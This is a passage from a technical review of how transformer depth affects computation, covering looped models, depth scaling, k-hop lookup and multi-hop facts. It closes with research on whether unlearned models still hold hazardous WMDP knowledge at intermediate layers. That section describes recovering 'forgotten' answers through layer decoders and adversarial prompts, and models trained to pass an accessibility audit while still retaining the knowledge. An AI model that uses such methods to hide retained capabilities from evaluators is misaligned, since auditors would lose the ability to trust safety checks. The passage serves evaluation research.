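A temperature can't change which token ranks first. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the model always scores one of them 4 logits above the other but is right only half the time. Its loss is 0.02 nats when it is right and 4.02 when it is wrong, an average of 2.02. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the lead and lowers the average loss to 1.13 nats, but the model gives the same answers and is still right half the time.

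Sona's top-ranked token was correct 71.5% of the time at full depth and 59.6% of the time after only one block. Temperature can't account for any of this 12-point fall, because changing the temperature doesn't change which token ranks first. A different kind of mismatch might account for some of it, since the rotations and matrices that researchers fit to intermediate layers can change the ranking.

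### Does training at several depths remove the mismatch?

Huginn suggests that it does. Its best temperature stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 from 1 to 32 loops, and temperature correction explained −0.6% of a 1.84-nat gap, which is practically nothing. But Huginn differs from Sona in size, data and design. For a fairer test, Dau and colleagues took one Sona checkpoint and continued its training for 1,000 steps in three ways:

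| Further training | Gap between one and eight block runs | Share due to temperature | Best T after one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 nats | 29.9% | 1.47 |
| Always eight runs | 1.39 nats | 27.3% | 1.43 |
| Random number of runs within each block | 0.79 nats | 34.0% | 1.41 |
| Only the first k runs, with k random from 1 to 8 | 0.12 nats | 5.1% | 1.07 |

The third version failed to remove the mismatch because it always ran both blocks, so the readout never received a vector directly from block A. In the last version, training used the same truncated models as the test. In a separate experiment, a model trained with five to eight runs still had a mismatch at one, two and four runs. Training therefore has to include the depths that researchers want to test, because varying the depth alone does not remove the mismatch.

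The training lowered loss after one block run by about 1.1 nats but raised loss at full depth from 1.44 to 1.58. Temperature had accounted for only 0.4 nats of the original gap, so the training did much more than correct the model's confidence. It may have fixed other kinds of mismatch, or taught the first run of block A to do what later runs used to do. So a small gap after such training doesn't show that the original model benefited little from its depth.

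Jin and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in Ouro-2.6B. At full depth, the model solved 82.2% of GSM8K problems after fine-tuning to answer from the first few loops, compared with 86.7% after matched fine-tuning on the last few loops.

### Which conclusions apply to ordinary models

The repeat control has no equivalent in an ordinary transformer, where each layer has its own weights and is trained on input from the layer below. Dau and colleagues still tried it on two 28-layer models. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, stopping after layer 14 gave a loss of 9.4 nats, and repeating layer 14 in place of the remaining layers raised it to 15.1. The first step of the decomposition was +47.9% in Sona but −35.9% in this model and −39.9% in Qwen3-1.7B. The finding that many block runs add no distinct computation therefore applies to Sona and can't be extended to ordinary layers.

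Readout mismatch also occurs when layers are removed from ordinary transformers, though its measured size depends on the text. On mathematics, a temperature correction explained 3.3% of the gap in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 14.5% in Qwen3-1.7B. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the share was 16.5% on general text, where the model is well calibrated at full depth. These figures contradict Dau and colleagues' concluding statement that removing layers from ordinary transformers produces no such artefact. The correction is small compared with the total damage. At half depth on mathematics, it lowers the loss of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only from 9.44 to 9.40 nats.

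Dau and colleagues also warn that this mismatch distorts the results of earlier layer-removal studies, including those by Gromov, Men and Shi and their colleagues. The warning applies to curves of loss or perplexity but not to the collapse in MMLU accuracy, because changing the temperature doesn't change which answer letter scores highest. Those studies also mostly kept the last layer, which limits the mismatch.

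Ouro's knowledge scores fall when it runs fewer steps, even though it keeps all its weights. A similar fall in a shortened ordinary model therefore doesn't show that the missing layers stored the facts. The remaining layers may store them but provide too few steps to use them.

*Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) converts ordinary pretrained transformers into looped models. Further training makes these models more accurate as the number of loops rises.

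## Shallow models and theory: what a given number of layers can compute

A model cut to 16 layers and a model trained with 16 layers from the start run the same number of steps for each token. They can still perform very differently, because the cut model's layers were trained as the lower part of a deeper model. Comparing the two helps show whether the cut model fails at a task because 16 layers are too few or because its layers weren't trained to do the task without the later ones.

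### Truncated models and models built shallow

The most direct comparison is an old one. BERT, a Google model from 2018, reads a whole text at once and serves mainly to classify it. Its standard version has 12 layers. Li, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *CascadeBERT*, tested it on film reviews (SST-2) and on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared three ways of using only k layers:

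- DeeBERT, an early-exit system that attaches a classifier to every layer of the 12-layer model
- the first k layers of BERT on their own, fine-tuned with a new classifier on top
- a small BERT with k layers, pretrained from scratch

They scored all three on the examples that DeeBERT had chosen to answer at each depth, which should have favoured DeeBERT. Both alternatives still beat it, and the models trained from scratch did so most clearly at shallow depths. The difference can be large on the full MNLI test set, where the 12-layer model scores 84.6%.

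| Speed-up over 12 layers | DeeBERT | First layers only, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 times | 74.4% | 79.9% (6 layers) |
| 3 times | 63.2% | 75.8% (4 layers) |
| 4 times | 55.8% | 74.8% (3 layers) |

Li and colleagues conclude that the shallow layers of a deep model lack high-level information about meaning. The last column suggests that this is partly because those layers have to prepare input for the layers above. The same three layers, starting from the same weights, reach 75% once they no longer have nine layers above them. Some of the gap also comes from DeeBERT's exit rule, which often gave high confidence scores to wrong answers in the lowest layers.

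In modern language models, Csordás and colleagues compared the residual streams of two separately trained models, Qwen2.5-1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen2.5-14B with 48. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map T that predicts the deep model's vector from the shallow model's, and measured the error

error = ‖h(deep) − T · h(shallow)‖ / ‖h(deep)‖

The error was lowest for layers at about the same relative depth, so the middle of one model best matched the middle of the other. The deep model did not complete all of the shallow model's computation before starting on something new. By this pattern, the 48-layer model stopped after layer 28 would resemble the small model at about layer 16, not the small model's final output. A deep model stopped early therefore tends to perform worse than a model built with that many layers could.

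Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. The error measure doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it mostly reflects the largest components of each vector. It would hardly change if the deeper model performed a new computation that altered the vector only slightly, even if that computation determined the answer to a hard question.

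### How loss falls with depth

If deeper models take smaller steps through similar work, extra layers should bring steady but shrinking gains. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tried to measure those gains. They used 203 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022 at many sizes, and fitted next-token loss as a sum of four terms:

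loss = c₁ / m^a + c₂ / ℓ^b + c₃ / D^g + L₀

Here m is the model's width (the length of its vectors), ℓ its number of layers and D the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that remains however large these become. The fitted exponent for depth, b, was 1.2 ± 0.3. Leaving out the first and last layers, which behave differently from the rest, gave 1.1 ± 0.2. Both values are compatible with b = 1, which would make the depth term inversely proportional to the number of layers.

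Doubling the depth multiplies that term by 2^−b and leaves the other three unchanged. With b = 1, a term that contributed 0.10 nats to the loss of a 24-layer model would contribute 0.05 at 48 layers and 0.025 at 96, so the second doubling would add twice as many layers as the first for half the gain. With b = 1.2, the first doubling would leave 0.044 nats. At the ends of the stated range, it would leave 0.054 nats with b = 0.9 and 0.035 with b = 1.5.

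The uncertainty is large partly because the deeper Chinchilla models are usually also wider, which makes the effects of depth and width hard to separate. The law describes models that were each trained at their own depth, so it can't predict the loss of a truncated model, part of which comes from readout mismatch.

### Why averaging would give this curve

Liu and colleagues considered three accounts of what layers do. Each layer might add a new level of abstraction, the layers might follow one smooth path in small steps, or many layers might apply similar, imperfect versions of the same correction, so that their errors partly cancel.

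The last account predicts the inverse law. Suppose ℓ layers each contribute 1/ℓ of a correction, with independent errors of variance σ². The combined error then has variance σ²/ℓ. Near the best possible prediction, the extra loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it also falls as 1/ℓ.

To choose between the accounts, they measured how much each layer rotated the residual stream. If layers added levels of abstraction, easy tokens should stop changing early. In Pythia-410M, only 0.4% of tokens did, mostly the first tokens of documents. Each middle layer rotated the rest by a similar amount, which was smaller in deeper models. Successive updates also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which doesn't fit a smooth path. In small networks trained to imitate a 128-layer network, the exponent approached 3 when the target followed a smooth path and training had converged, but stayed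 near 1 when each target layer had its own random weights.

This evidence is stronger against smooth paths than against distinct functions, because two layers can turn a vector by the same angle while performing different functions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't show what individual layers do and that another mechanism might produce the same law.

They also left open why layers would come to act as an average. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer one possible reason in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*. Their small models received a list of items with numerical labels, and had to find the two items most similar to a new one and average their labels. With a simplified, linear form of attention, performance stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax attention, which can concentrate on a few items, the part of the loss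 that depth could remove fell roughly as 1/L, where L is the number of layers, for every data distribution they tried.

They split the loss exactly. Squaring the average of L errors gives L products of an error with itself and L(L − 1) products of two different errors. If A is the mean of the first kind and C the mean of the second,

loss = C + (A − C) / L

With A = 1 and C = 0.2, the loss is 1 for one layer, 0.6 for two, 0.4 for four and 0.3 for eight. It never falls below 0.2, because averaging can't remove an error that all the layers share.

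In the main experiments, every layer read the same unchanged list and the model divided each layer's output by the number of layers, L, so the design made the model average the layers' outputs. Training made the layers' errors differ enough to cancel out. Versions closer to an ordinary transformer showed similar signs, but Peng and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism operates in full language models.

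### What a repeated layer is worth

If extra layers help by making different errors, running the same layer again should help less than adding a new one. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) measured the difference in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* by training 116 models that all ran 20 layers per token. In each model, two input layers and two output layers ran once. The 16 steps between them came from 16 separate layers or from a smaller block run repeatedly (eight layers twice, four layers four times or two layers eight times).

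They fitted the loss with an effective number of parameters:

effective parameters = N(once) + r^φ · N(looped)

where r is the number of loops. If φ is 1, a repeated block is worth as much as new layers, and if φ is 0, repetition adds nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes through a block are then worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9, blocks of separate layers. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops matched an ordinary model with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

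The value of a loop depends on the model's architecture and training. It rose to 0.65 when the models carried two parallel residual streams between loops, and fell to 0.38 when training computed gradients only for the later loops. Repeated layers came closer to matching new ones on questions about knowledge and reading comprehension than on loss. On mathematical word problems, these small models showed no consistent difference.

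Because every model ran 20 layers, the study measures how much separate weights help when the number of steps is fixed. Ouro's scores at one to four loops measure how much extra steps help when the weights stay the same. A loop helps less than separate layers do, which fits the averaging account but doesn't confirm it, since separate layers also have more room to store facts.

### A task that needs more layers

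Loss on ordinary text is an average over millions of tokens, and perhaps few of them need several steps in a fixed order. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied an artificial task, k-hop lookup, to find out how many layers such steps require, in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*.

One hop means finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and moving to the symbol after it. In their example, the sequence is

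b a e b c a b e b d e a

The last symbol is a. The previous a is in position 6, and b follows it, so the one-hop answer is b. The second hop starts from that b, in position 7. The previous b is in position 4, and c follows it, so the two-hop answer is c. A third hop is impossible because no earlier c exists.

A transformer can follow k hops in far fewer than k layers because it works on all positions at once. In a chain where A leads to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, the first two layers give every position its own next stop. In the third layer, A attends to B and copies B's next stop, C, as its two-hop destination. At the same time, C gets E from D. In the fourth layer, A attends to C and copies E, which is four hops away. Each further layer doubles the distance.

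Sanford and colleagues prove that this takes ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. One attention head per layer is enough, and the vectors need not grow with k or the length of the text.

They also argue that a much shallower transformer cannot do k-hop lookup, but that result depends on an unproved conjecture about networks of computers that exchange messages in rounds. The computers must determine whether a set of points is joined in one large ring or two rings of half the size. According to the conjecture, if the computers have limited memory, the number of rounds they need grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of points. Sanford and colleagues show that such a network can simulate a transformer using a fixed number of rounds per layer, so a transformer that solved k-hop lookup with too few layers would disprove the conjecture.

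The lower bound has further conditions:

- The width multiplied by the number of heads must grow more slowly than k. A wide enough model could gather the whole input in one vector and solve the task at once.
- The number of hops must grow as a power of the text's length, and no faster than its square root.
- The numbers inside the model have limited precision, of the order of log N bits for a text of N tokens.

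The proof allows the model to compute anything within a single position. Real MLPs are less capable, so this assumption strengthens the lower bound. But it also makes the positive result a weaker guide to real models, because training may not find a construction that works on paper.

On this task, training did seem to find the doubling method. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens and up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for up to four hops, five for eight and six for 16, as the formula predicts, and the attention patterns resembled the method's intermediate steps. If a six-layer model works this way, stopping it one layer early would leave it with an eight-hop result and no answer to a 16-hop question, so the ability to answer such questions would appear at a particular depth.

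### How written steps relax the limit

A model that writes down an intermediate result can use it as input for the next token, starting again from the first layer. The number of layers then limits the computation for each token but not for the whole answer. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can solve k-hop lookup by writing a number of tokens proportional to k, and that it must write at least k tokens unless it is very wide.

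| Hops | Layers needed without written steps | Written tokens needed with one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | at least 4 |
| 16 | 6 | at least 16 |
| 1,024 | 12 | at least 1,024 |

Writing out intermediate steps is therefore a slow substitute for depth on this task, because the model follows the hops one at a time when it writes, whereas each added layer doubles the number of hops it can follow. The proof covers only one-layer models, and Sanford and colleagues leave open how a few more layers would change this tradeoff.

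Depth still matters when a model writes out its steps, because the model has to work out which step to write. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. Each problem described how several quantities depended on one another, with the sentences in random order, and the models learned to write solutions one operation at a time. A model with 16 layers and a width of 576 solved longer problems than a model with four layers and a width of 1,920, even though the four-layer model was twice as large.

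They attribute this to planning. Suppose a problem states that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. The shortest solution computes X and then Y, skipping E. To start on that solution, the model must trace the dependencies back from Y before it writes anything, which resembles k-hop lookup.

Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a 12-layer model's vectors at the end of the question to predict which quantities were needed. The classifiers were 99.8% accurate on problems with 15 operations, the longest in training, and 94.7% accurate on problems with 23. When the model wrote an unnecessary step, the classifier had usually marked that quantity as needed, so the mistake was usually present before the model began writing. This makes planning a plausible explanation for the advantage of depth, although it doesn't prove that the four-layer model failed for lack of a plan.

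The result may also help explain why models with missing layers did so badly on AIME24 even when they could write thousands of tokens. More text gives a model more steps, but each step still has to fit into the remaining layers.

### Facts resolved too late

The formula for k-hop lookup gives only three layers for two hops. Yet models with 32 or more layers often fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", even when they can name John Lennon as the performer and Yoko Ono as Lennon's spouse. The difference is that k-hop lookup uses information in the prompt, which every layer can reach through attention, while facts about Lennon are stored in the model's weights, and each layer can use only its own weights.

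Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, examined such questions in six models. To see when a vector represented Lennon, they inserted it into a different prompt that led the model to describe what the vector represented. They looked for the intermediate entity at the end of "Imagine" and for the final answer at the last token of the question. They also tried to repair failures by back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier one at the same token, so that the model runs through some of its layers a second time.

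| Model | Layers | Lennon first found, right answers | Lennon first found, wrong answers | Ono first found, right answers | Failures repaired at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 56% |
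| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 62% |

The middle columns give layer numbers averaged over all the questions, with Lennon standing for the intermediate entity and Ono for the answer. In every model, the intermediate entity appeared before the answer. A model stopped between those two layers would have identified the performer but not yet the spouse.

Biran and colleagues suggest that many failures happen because models retrieve the first fact too late, after the layers that could have supplied the second have already run. The timing clearly supports this in Llama 3 8B, where the intermediate entity appeared three layers later in questions the model got wrong than in those it got right. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in questions the models got wrong, so late retrieval can't be the whole explanation.

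The repair rates are also generous because a question counted as repaired if any combination of source and target layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 combinations. Guessing a person's name is much harder than guessing between two labels, so chance is unlikely to explain rates of 36% to 62%. But inserting vectors from unrelated questions would show how often a disturbance alone displaces a wrong answer. Biran and colleagues present back-patching as a method of analysis, since nobody yet knows how to choose the layers in advance.

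These results are compatible with those of Csordás and colleagues, who found no general shift towards later layers as questions gained more hops. A model can resolve two facts in order without using more of its depth for harder questions, and it may fail when its layers can't resolve the facts in the order a question requires.

### Averaging within a sequence of stages

Averaging implies that many layers are interchangeable, whereas two-step facts require some layers to run before others. Both can be true if the layers form groups. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers within a group have similar roles, while the groups do different jobs in sequence. A deeper model would then have larger groups rather than more groups.

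Suppose a task needs three stages and a 24-layer model gives eight layers to each. If errors within a stage average out, removing one layer raises that stage's squared error by a seventh, which may not change any answers. Removing all eight leaves out a stage the task needs, however good the other 16 layers are. A 48-layer model with 16 layers per stage would have half the squared error but still need three stages. This would explain why layers at the same relative depth match across models, and why models can lose most single layers with little harm but fail when a long enough run of layers is removed.

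The fitted loss curve can't rule out such stages. If one token in a hundred depended on a complete sequence, and failing at it added 3 nats to that token's loss, the average loss would rise by only 0.03 nats.

There is still little direct evidence for the groups. Liu and colleagues traced how Pythia-12B completes a single prompt about the location of the Space Needle. They found two groups of layers that could restore the answer, an earlier one that gathers information about the building and a later one that extracts "Seattle". The deletion experiments by Gromov and colleagues offer broader but indirect support, because the Llama 2 models collapsed on MMLU after losing a similar share of their layers, whatever their depth. If question answering needed a fixed number of layers, the 80-layer model should have been able to lose a much larger share than the 32-layer one before collapsing.

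## Testing for hazardous knowledge at intermediate layers

Safety researchers could read the intermediate layers of a model that no longer answers dangerous questions, to check whether the knowledge is still there. Several groups have tried this, with mixed results. Researchers could also remove layers from a capable model and use it as a stand-in for a weaker one, to see how much general ability a hazardous task requires. There is hardly any direct evidence on this second use, and the results on harmless tasks are discouraging.

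### What WMDP measures

The usual test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It uses the same format and scoring as MMLU. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the test, reports that the developers left out questions that domain experts had flagged as sensitive. A high score therefore shows that a model has relevant background knowledge but does not show that it could carry out an attack.

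Researchers mostly use WMDP to evaluate unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Even after complete unlearning, a model can score above the 25% expected from guessing if some of the questions are harmless. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions harmless. A model that guessed on the other 108 and kept its usual accuracy of 58% on these 20 would score 30%. If it got all 20 right, it would score 37%.

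WMDP also comes with texts that researchers use as unlearning material, but these don't cover all the questions. *SHRED* (2026) searched the texts for keywords from each correct answer and found at least one for 93% of the biology questions but only 46% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of the matches were coincidental.

### WMDP answers at every layer

*The WMDP Benchmark* tested two unlearned models with linear probes, simple classifiers that use a layer's vector to choose one of the four answer letters. The researchers trained the probes on half the questions and tested them on the other half. In Zephyr-7B, a 32-layer model, unlearning had cut accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, and the researchers took this as evidence that unlearning had not merely hidden the knowledge.

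Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, applied the logit lens to the biology questions. They compared the original Zephyr-7B with three versions, each altered by a different method. RMU disrupts the model's internal vectors on hazardous text, NPO makes the unwanted answers less likely, and DPO trains the model to refuse.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Accuracy at the output | Accuracy at the best layer |
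|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 48.2% |

The three altered models score almost equally low at the output, but many correct answers can still be read from an earlier layer of the model trained to refuse. Picking the best layer after seeing the results inflates these scores slightly. If the answers from all 32 layers were random guesses, the best layer would typically score about 27.5% on the 1,273 questions. This could explain the two extra points after RMU, but not the nine after NPO or the 20 after DPO.

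A low score at an early layer is not evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The original model's answers became readable only at layer 19, so the logit lens would have missed most of its knowledge in the first half of the network. Later layers may still have to retrieve the fact, as in the Beats Music example, and readout mismatch can hide a fact that is already there. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect benchmark questions in training data, makes the general point that a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at that position.

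### A decoder trained at every layer

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, September 2026) reports that unlearned models retain much more knowledge than can be seen in their answers. It begins with a proof that this is possible. Suppose the last layer's vector contains two numbers, a and s, and the readout gives one token the score a + 5s and another the score −a + 5s. Changing s moves both scores equally, and the softmax cancels equal changes, so s does not affect the answer, though a different readout could still recover s.

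The general result gives separate limits for the output and the vector. Let μ be the average position along some direction in the vector for each possible answer, and let τ² be the variance of random noise along that direction. Then

information in the output ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

information in the vector ≥ ½ · log(1 + N(μ) / τ²)

Here ε measures how unevenly a shift in that direction changes the token scores, and N(μ) measures how spread out the values of μ are. Only the output's limit depends on the readout. If ε is zero, the output contains no information about the answer, however much the vector contains. The proof doesn't show that unlearning methods produce this situation.

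To find out, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's output matrix and learned to produce the supposedly forgotten answers from that layer's vectors, while the layers themselves stayed fixed. In effect, this is an early exit with a readout trained on the sensitive material. The decoders trained on 80% of the questions and were tested on the remaining 20%. The study used three benchmarks:

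| Benchmark | Material | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 400 questions about 20 invented authors | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Whether the response implies the right answer |
| MUSE-News | 100 news articles and 100 questions about BBC news | Llama2-7B | Overlap with the true text or answer |
| WMDP-Bio | Biology questions without the answer options | Zephyr-7B | Grade from another language model |

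On TOFU, almost every unlearned model leaked more through the decoders than through its own answers. On MUSE-News, the outputs reproduced almost none of the forgotten articles word for word, but the decoders recovered a significant amount at several layers. On WMDP-Bio, three unlearning methods scored nearly zero at the output, but the decoders recovered substantial content. RMU, which had withstood the linear probes, also leaked heavily. Reisizadeh and colleagues plot these amounts by layer but give no exact figures.

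One example is a question about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. The decoders at layer 28 of the same models all gave the correct year, 2005.

The WMDP-Bio results and the word-for-word test are the clearest cases of knowledge missing from the output. In the other tests, the unlearned models' answers still showed some of the knowledge. On the news questions, the original Llama2-7B scored 63.7 and the unlearned versions scored between 38.7 and 53.4. On TOFU, the score fell from 26.7 to between 15.6 and 22.4.

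### Reading an answer or learning it

Like a tuned lens, a trained decoder can add information that the layer does not contain. It can memorize its training examples, which is easy for a large decoder. The output matrix of Llama2-7B has about 131 million weights, while a linear probe that chooses between four letters has about 16,000. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested on held-out questions, which prevents memorized answers from counting.

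A decoder can learn patterns that training and test questions share, even when the test questions are held out. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU and so could not have known anything about TOFU's invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each author, and trained the model on 100 to 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on the rest rose significantly.

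The decoders might have benefited in the same way. TOFU's 400 questions include 20 on each author, so a random split puts about 16 of each author's questions in the training set. A decoder might learn to guess an author's language or genre from the author's birthplace and book titles. Keeping all the questions about an author in the same set would prevent this, but Reisizadeh and colleagues say only that they split the questions.

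Researchers who study probes have a standard control for what the probe itself can learn. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) trains the same probe on a second task with randomly assigned labels, which it can solve only by memorizing. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

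If a probe scores 70% on the real task and 65% on the control, most of its accuracy may come from what the probe itself learned in training rather than from what the model represents. Belinkov also notes that probes can decode a significant amount of information even from random features.

For unlearning, a more direct control is to train the same decoder on a model that never saw the material. If the decoder recovered 40% of the answers from the unlearned model and 35% from the unexposed one, retained knowledge could account for at most five percentage points. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) shows how to build such a pair by training one copy of a model on invented facts and another on the identical sequence of texts without the facts to be forgotten. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not train decoders on an unexposed model, so their study can't separate what the layers retained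 from what the decoders learned. Shared patterns probably don't explain all the recovered text, especially in the news articles, but the amount of real leakage is uncertain.

The same control is hard to apply to WMDP because the relevant knowledge is spread through ordinary training data and there is no matched model that lacks it. *Excess Separability* uses a substitute that might help. It combines random labels with the strongest classifier researchers can build from only the questions' surface features.

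### Measuring without a trained decoder

A model that has not unlearned the facts can be used instead of a trained decoder. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, took vectors from an unlearned model at the positions where it predicts a name or other key detail. They inserted these vectors into the original model and ran its remaining layers. If the original model becomes less likely to give the answer, the inserted vectors lack something needed to produce it.

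They repeated the test with vectors from a model that never saw the facts. For each layer,

erasure = drop with the unlearned model's vectors / drop with the unexposed model's vectors

where the drop is in the log-probability of the answer, and the ratio can't go below 0 or above 1. If the unexposed model's vectors lower it by 2 nats and the unlearned model's by 0.5, the erasure at that layer is 0.25. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to layers where the unexposed model's vectors cause a larger drop.

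In a check on TOFU, the score separated 30 models trained on the forgotten facts from 30 that were not. Given a random model from each group, it ranked the two correctly 97% of the time. A logit lens measure that also used an unexposed model for comparison was correct 93% of the time, so much of the benefit may come from having a good baseline.

### The J-Access audit and later recovery

The J-Access audit from August 2026 also avoids training on the forgotten answers. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, apply it with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the vector at a later one. They average these effects over ordinary text to get a matrix J(l) for each layer, and compute

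scores = W · norm( J(l) · x(l) )

As with the tuned lens, a matrix translates the vector before the readout, but here it comes from the model's own later computation.

Each audit question refers to a forgotten TOFU author without giving the name. The knowledge counts as accessible if any part of the name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the chosen layers and positions. The audit includes only questions where the model's own response doesn't contain the name. Searching many layers would normally inflate the result, but the audit gives an unexposed model the same number of chances:

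J-Access = (audited model − unexposed model) / (original model − unexposed model)

If the name were accessible for 60% of questions in the original model, 20% in the unexposed model and 40% in the audited model, J-Access would be 0.5.

Song and colleagues audited 398 publicly released models, each treated with one of eight unlearning methods. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models showed more access than the unexposed model. The signal did not appear for similar authors that the models had never seen, and it agreed fairly well with the measure by Lee and colleagues, with a rank correlation of −0.72. The correlation is negative because one measures access and the other erasure.

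They then tested whether the audit predicted the recovery of forgotten knowledge. They took some of the models, trained them further on a few of the forgotten authors, and measured how much knowledge of the other forgotten authors returned. They gave the same training to a model that had not been exposed to these authors before, and subtracted its gains from those of the other models.

| What they compared with J-Access | Rank correlation |
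|---|---|
| Recovery, all tested models | +0.35 |
| Recovery, within each unlearning method | +0.45 |
| The same, when the audit also looks for words from the answers | +0.71 |
| Number of training steps before recovery | −0.70 |
| Recovery, only models that passed the forgetting test | +0.18 |

The audit therefore forecasts recovery to some extent, particularly its speed. It works worst for models that already seem to have forgotten, which are the ones an auditor would most want to check. It also can't predict which facts will return. In the version of this prediction test that Song and colleagues specified in advance, the audit ranked a fact that returned above one that didn't 50.4% of the time, where chance is 50%.

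A low audit score is unreliable if developers have trained a model to achieve it, because the training can lower the score without removing the knowledge. When Song and colleagues added a penalty on accessibility during unlearning, J-Access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that later returned rose from 28% to 39%.

All of these models had learned about invented authors. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead applied the Jacobian lens to three small Qwen1.5 models given harmful requests. They compared versions that had received only safety training with versions trained on 1,000 harmful examples before safety training. Both kinds refused almost everything. At each layer, they counted how many of the 20 highest-scoring tokens named a harmful goal or a means to it. The difference between the two versions' counts was near zero at the first layer and larger in the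 middle and later layers.

The effect was small, though. The largest difference in any model, averaged over most of the middle and later layers, was 0.106 tokens, or about one extra word in every nine lists of 20. Such words are also poor evidence of dangerous knowledge. In one example, the lens showed "phishing" while the model refused a request involving deception. A model may need that concept to recognize the request as harmful, so the word doesn't show that the model could carry out the task.

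### Truncated models as stand-ins for weaker ones

An evaluator might want to know at what level of general ability a model becomes useful for a dangerous task. Removing more and more layers from a strong model seems to be an easy way to make a series of weaker models for this test. No one appears to have published WMDP results for models with deleted layers. The closest evidence comes from layer-by-layer readings of Zephyr-7B and tests of Ouro and Huginn on harmful requests at different loop counts.

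Results on harmless tasks suggest that WMDP scores could overstate how dangerous a shortened model is. On MMLU, which is also multiple-choice, some shortened models keep most of their score while failing at written mathematics. A shortened model might therefore still recognize the correct option in a biology question but be unable to plan a procedure or to notice and correct an error.

Results might also differ between biology and cybersecurity. *DART-ing Through the Drift* (2026) removed neurons from one layer at a time and reports that removing them from later layers often left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, and that accuracy on high-school biology often improved. WMDP's cybersecurity questions include reasoning about source code, which may need more of the network. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that the choice of layer to intervene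 on mattered more for these questions than for TOFU, and attributes this to the reasoning they require.

The error can also go the other way if a deletion breaks only the step that turns knowledge into a letter. Feng and colleagues found that answer format strongly affects scores on WMDP itself. They gave the biology questions to a model that had undergone unlearning, using an adversarial prompt designed to bring back its answers. The model scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four letters and 26.3% when it had to write the answer.

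Deleting the same number of layers can preserve a model's MMLU score or reduce it to near chance, depending on which layers are deleted, so the number alone doesn't define a level of ability. Su and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Qwen3-1.7B in six ways and tested the resulting models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would average 35%. The full model averaged 60.0%, and the shortened ones between 44.2% and 47.1%. The shortened model with the lowest average had the best perplexity of the six, so their ranking depends on the measure.

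Matching a shortened model to a real weaker one by multiple-choice score would not solve the problem, because the two could still differ widely in mathematics, as the Minitron models did. Shortening can also weaken refusals more than ability, as it did in one Ouro model, so a test based on harmful requests would measure willingness to answer as well as ability. For hazard tests, a model trained at the smaller size is a more reliable comparison than a larger model with layers removed.

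## Removing hazardous abilities by layer

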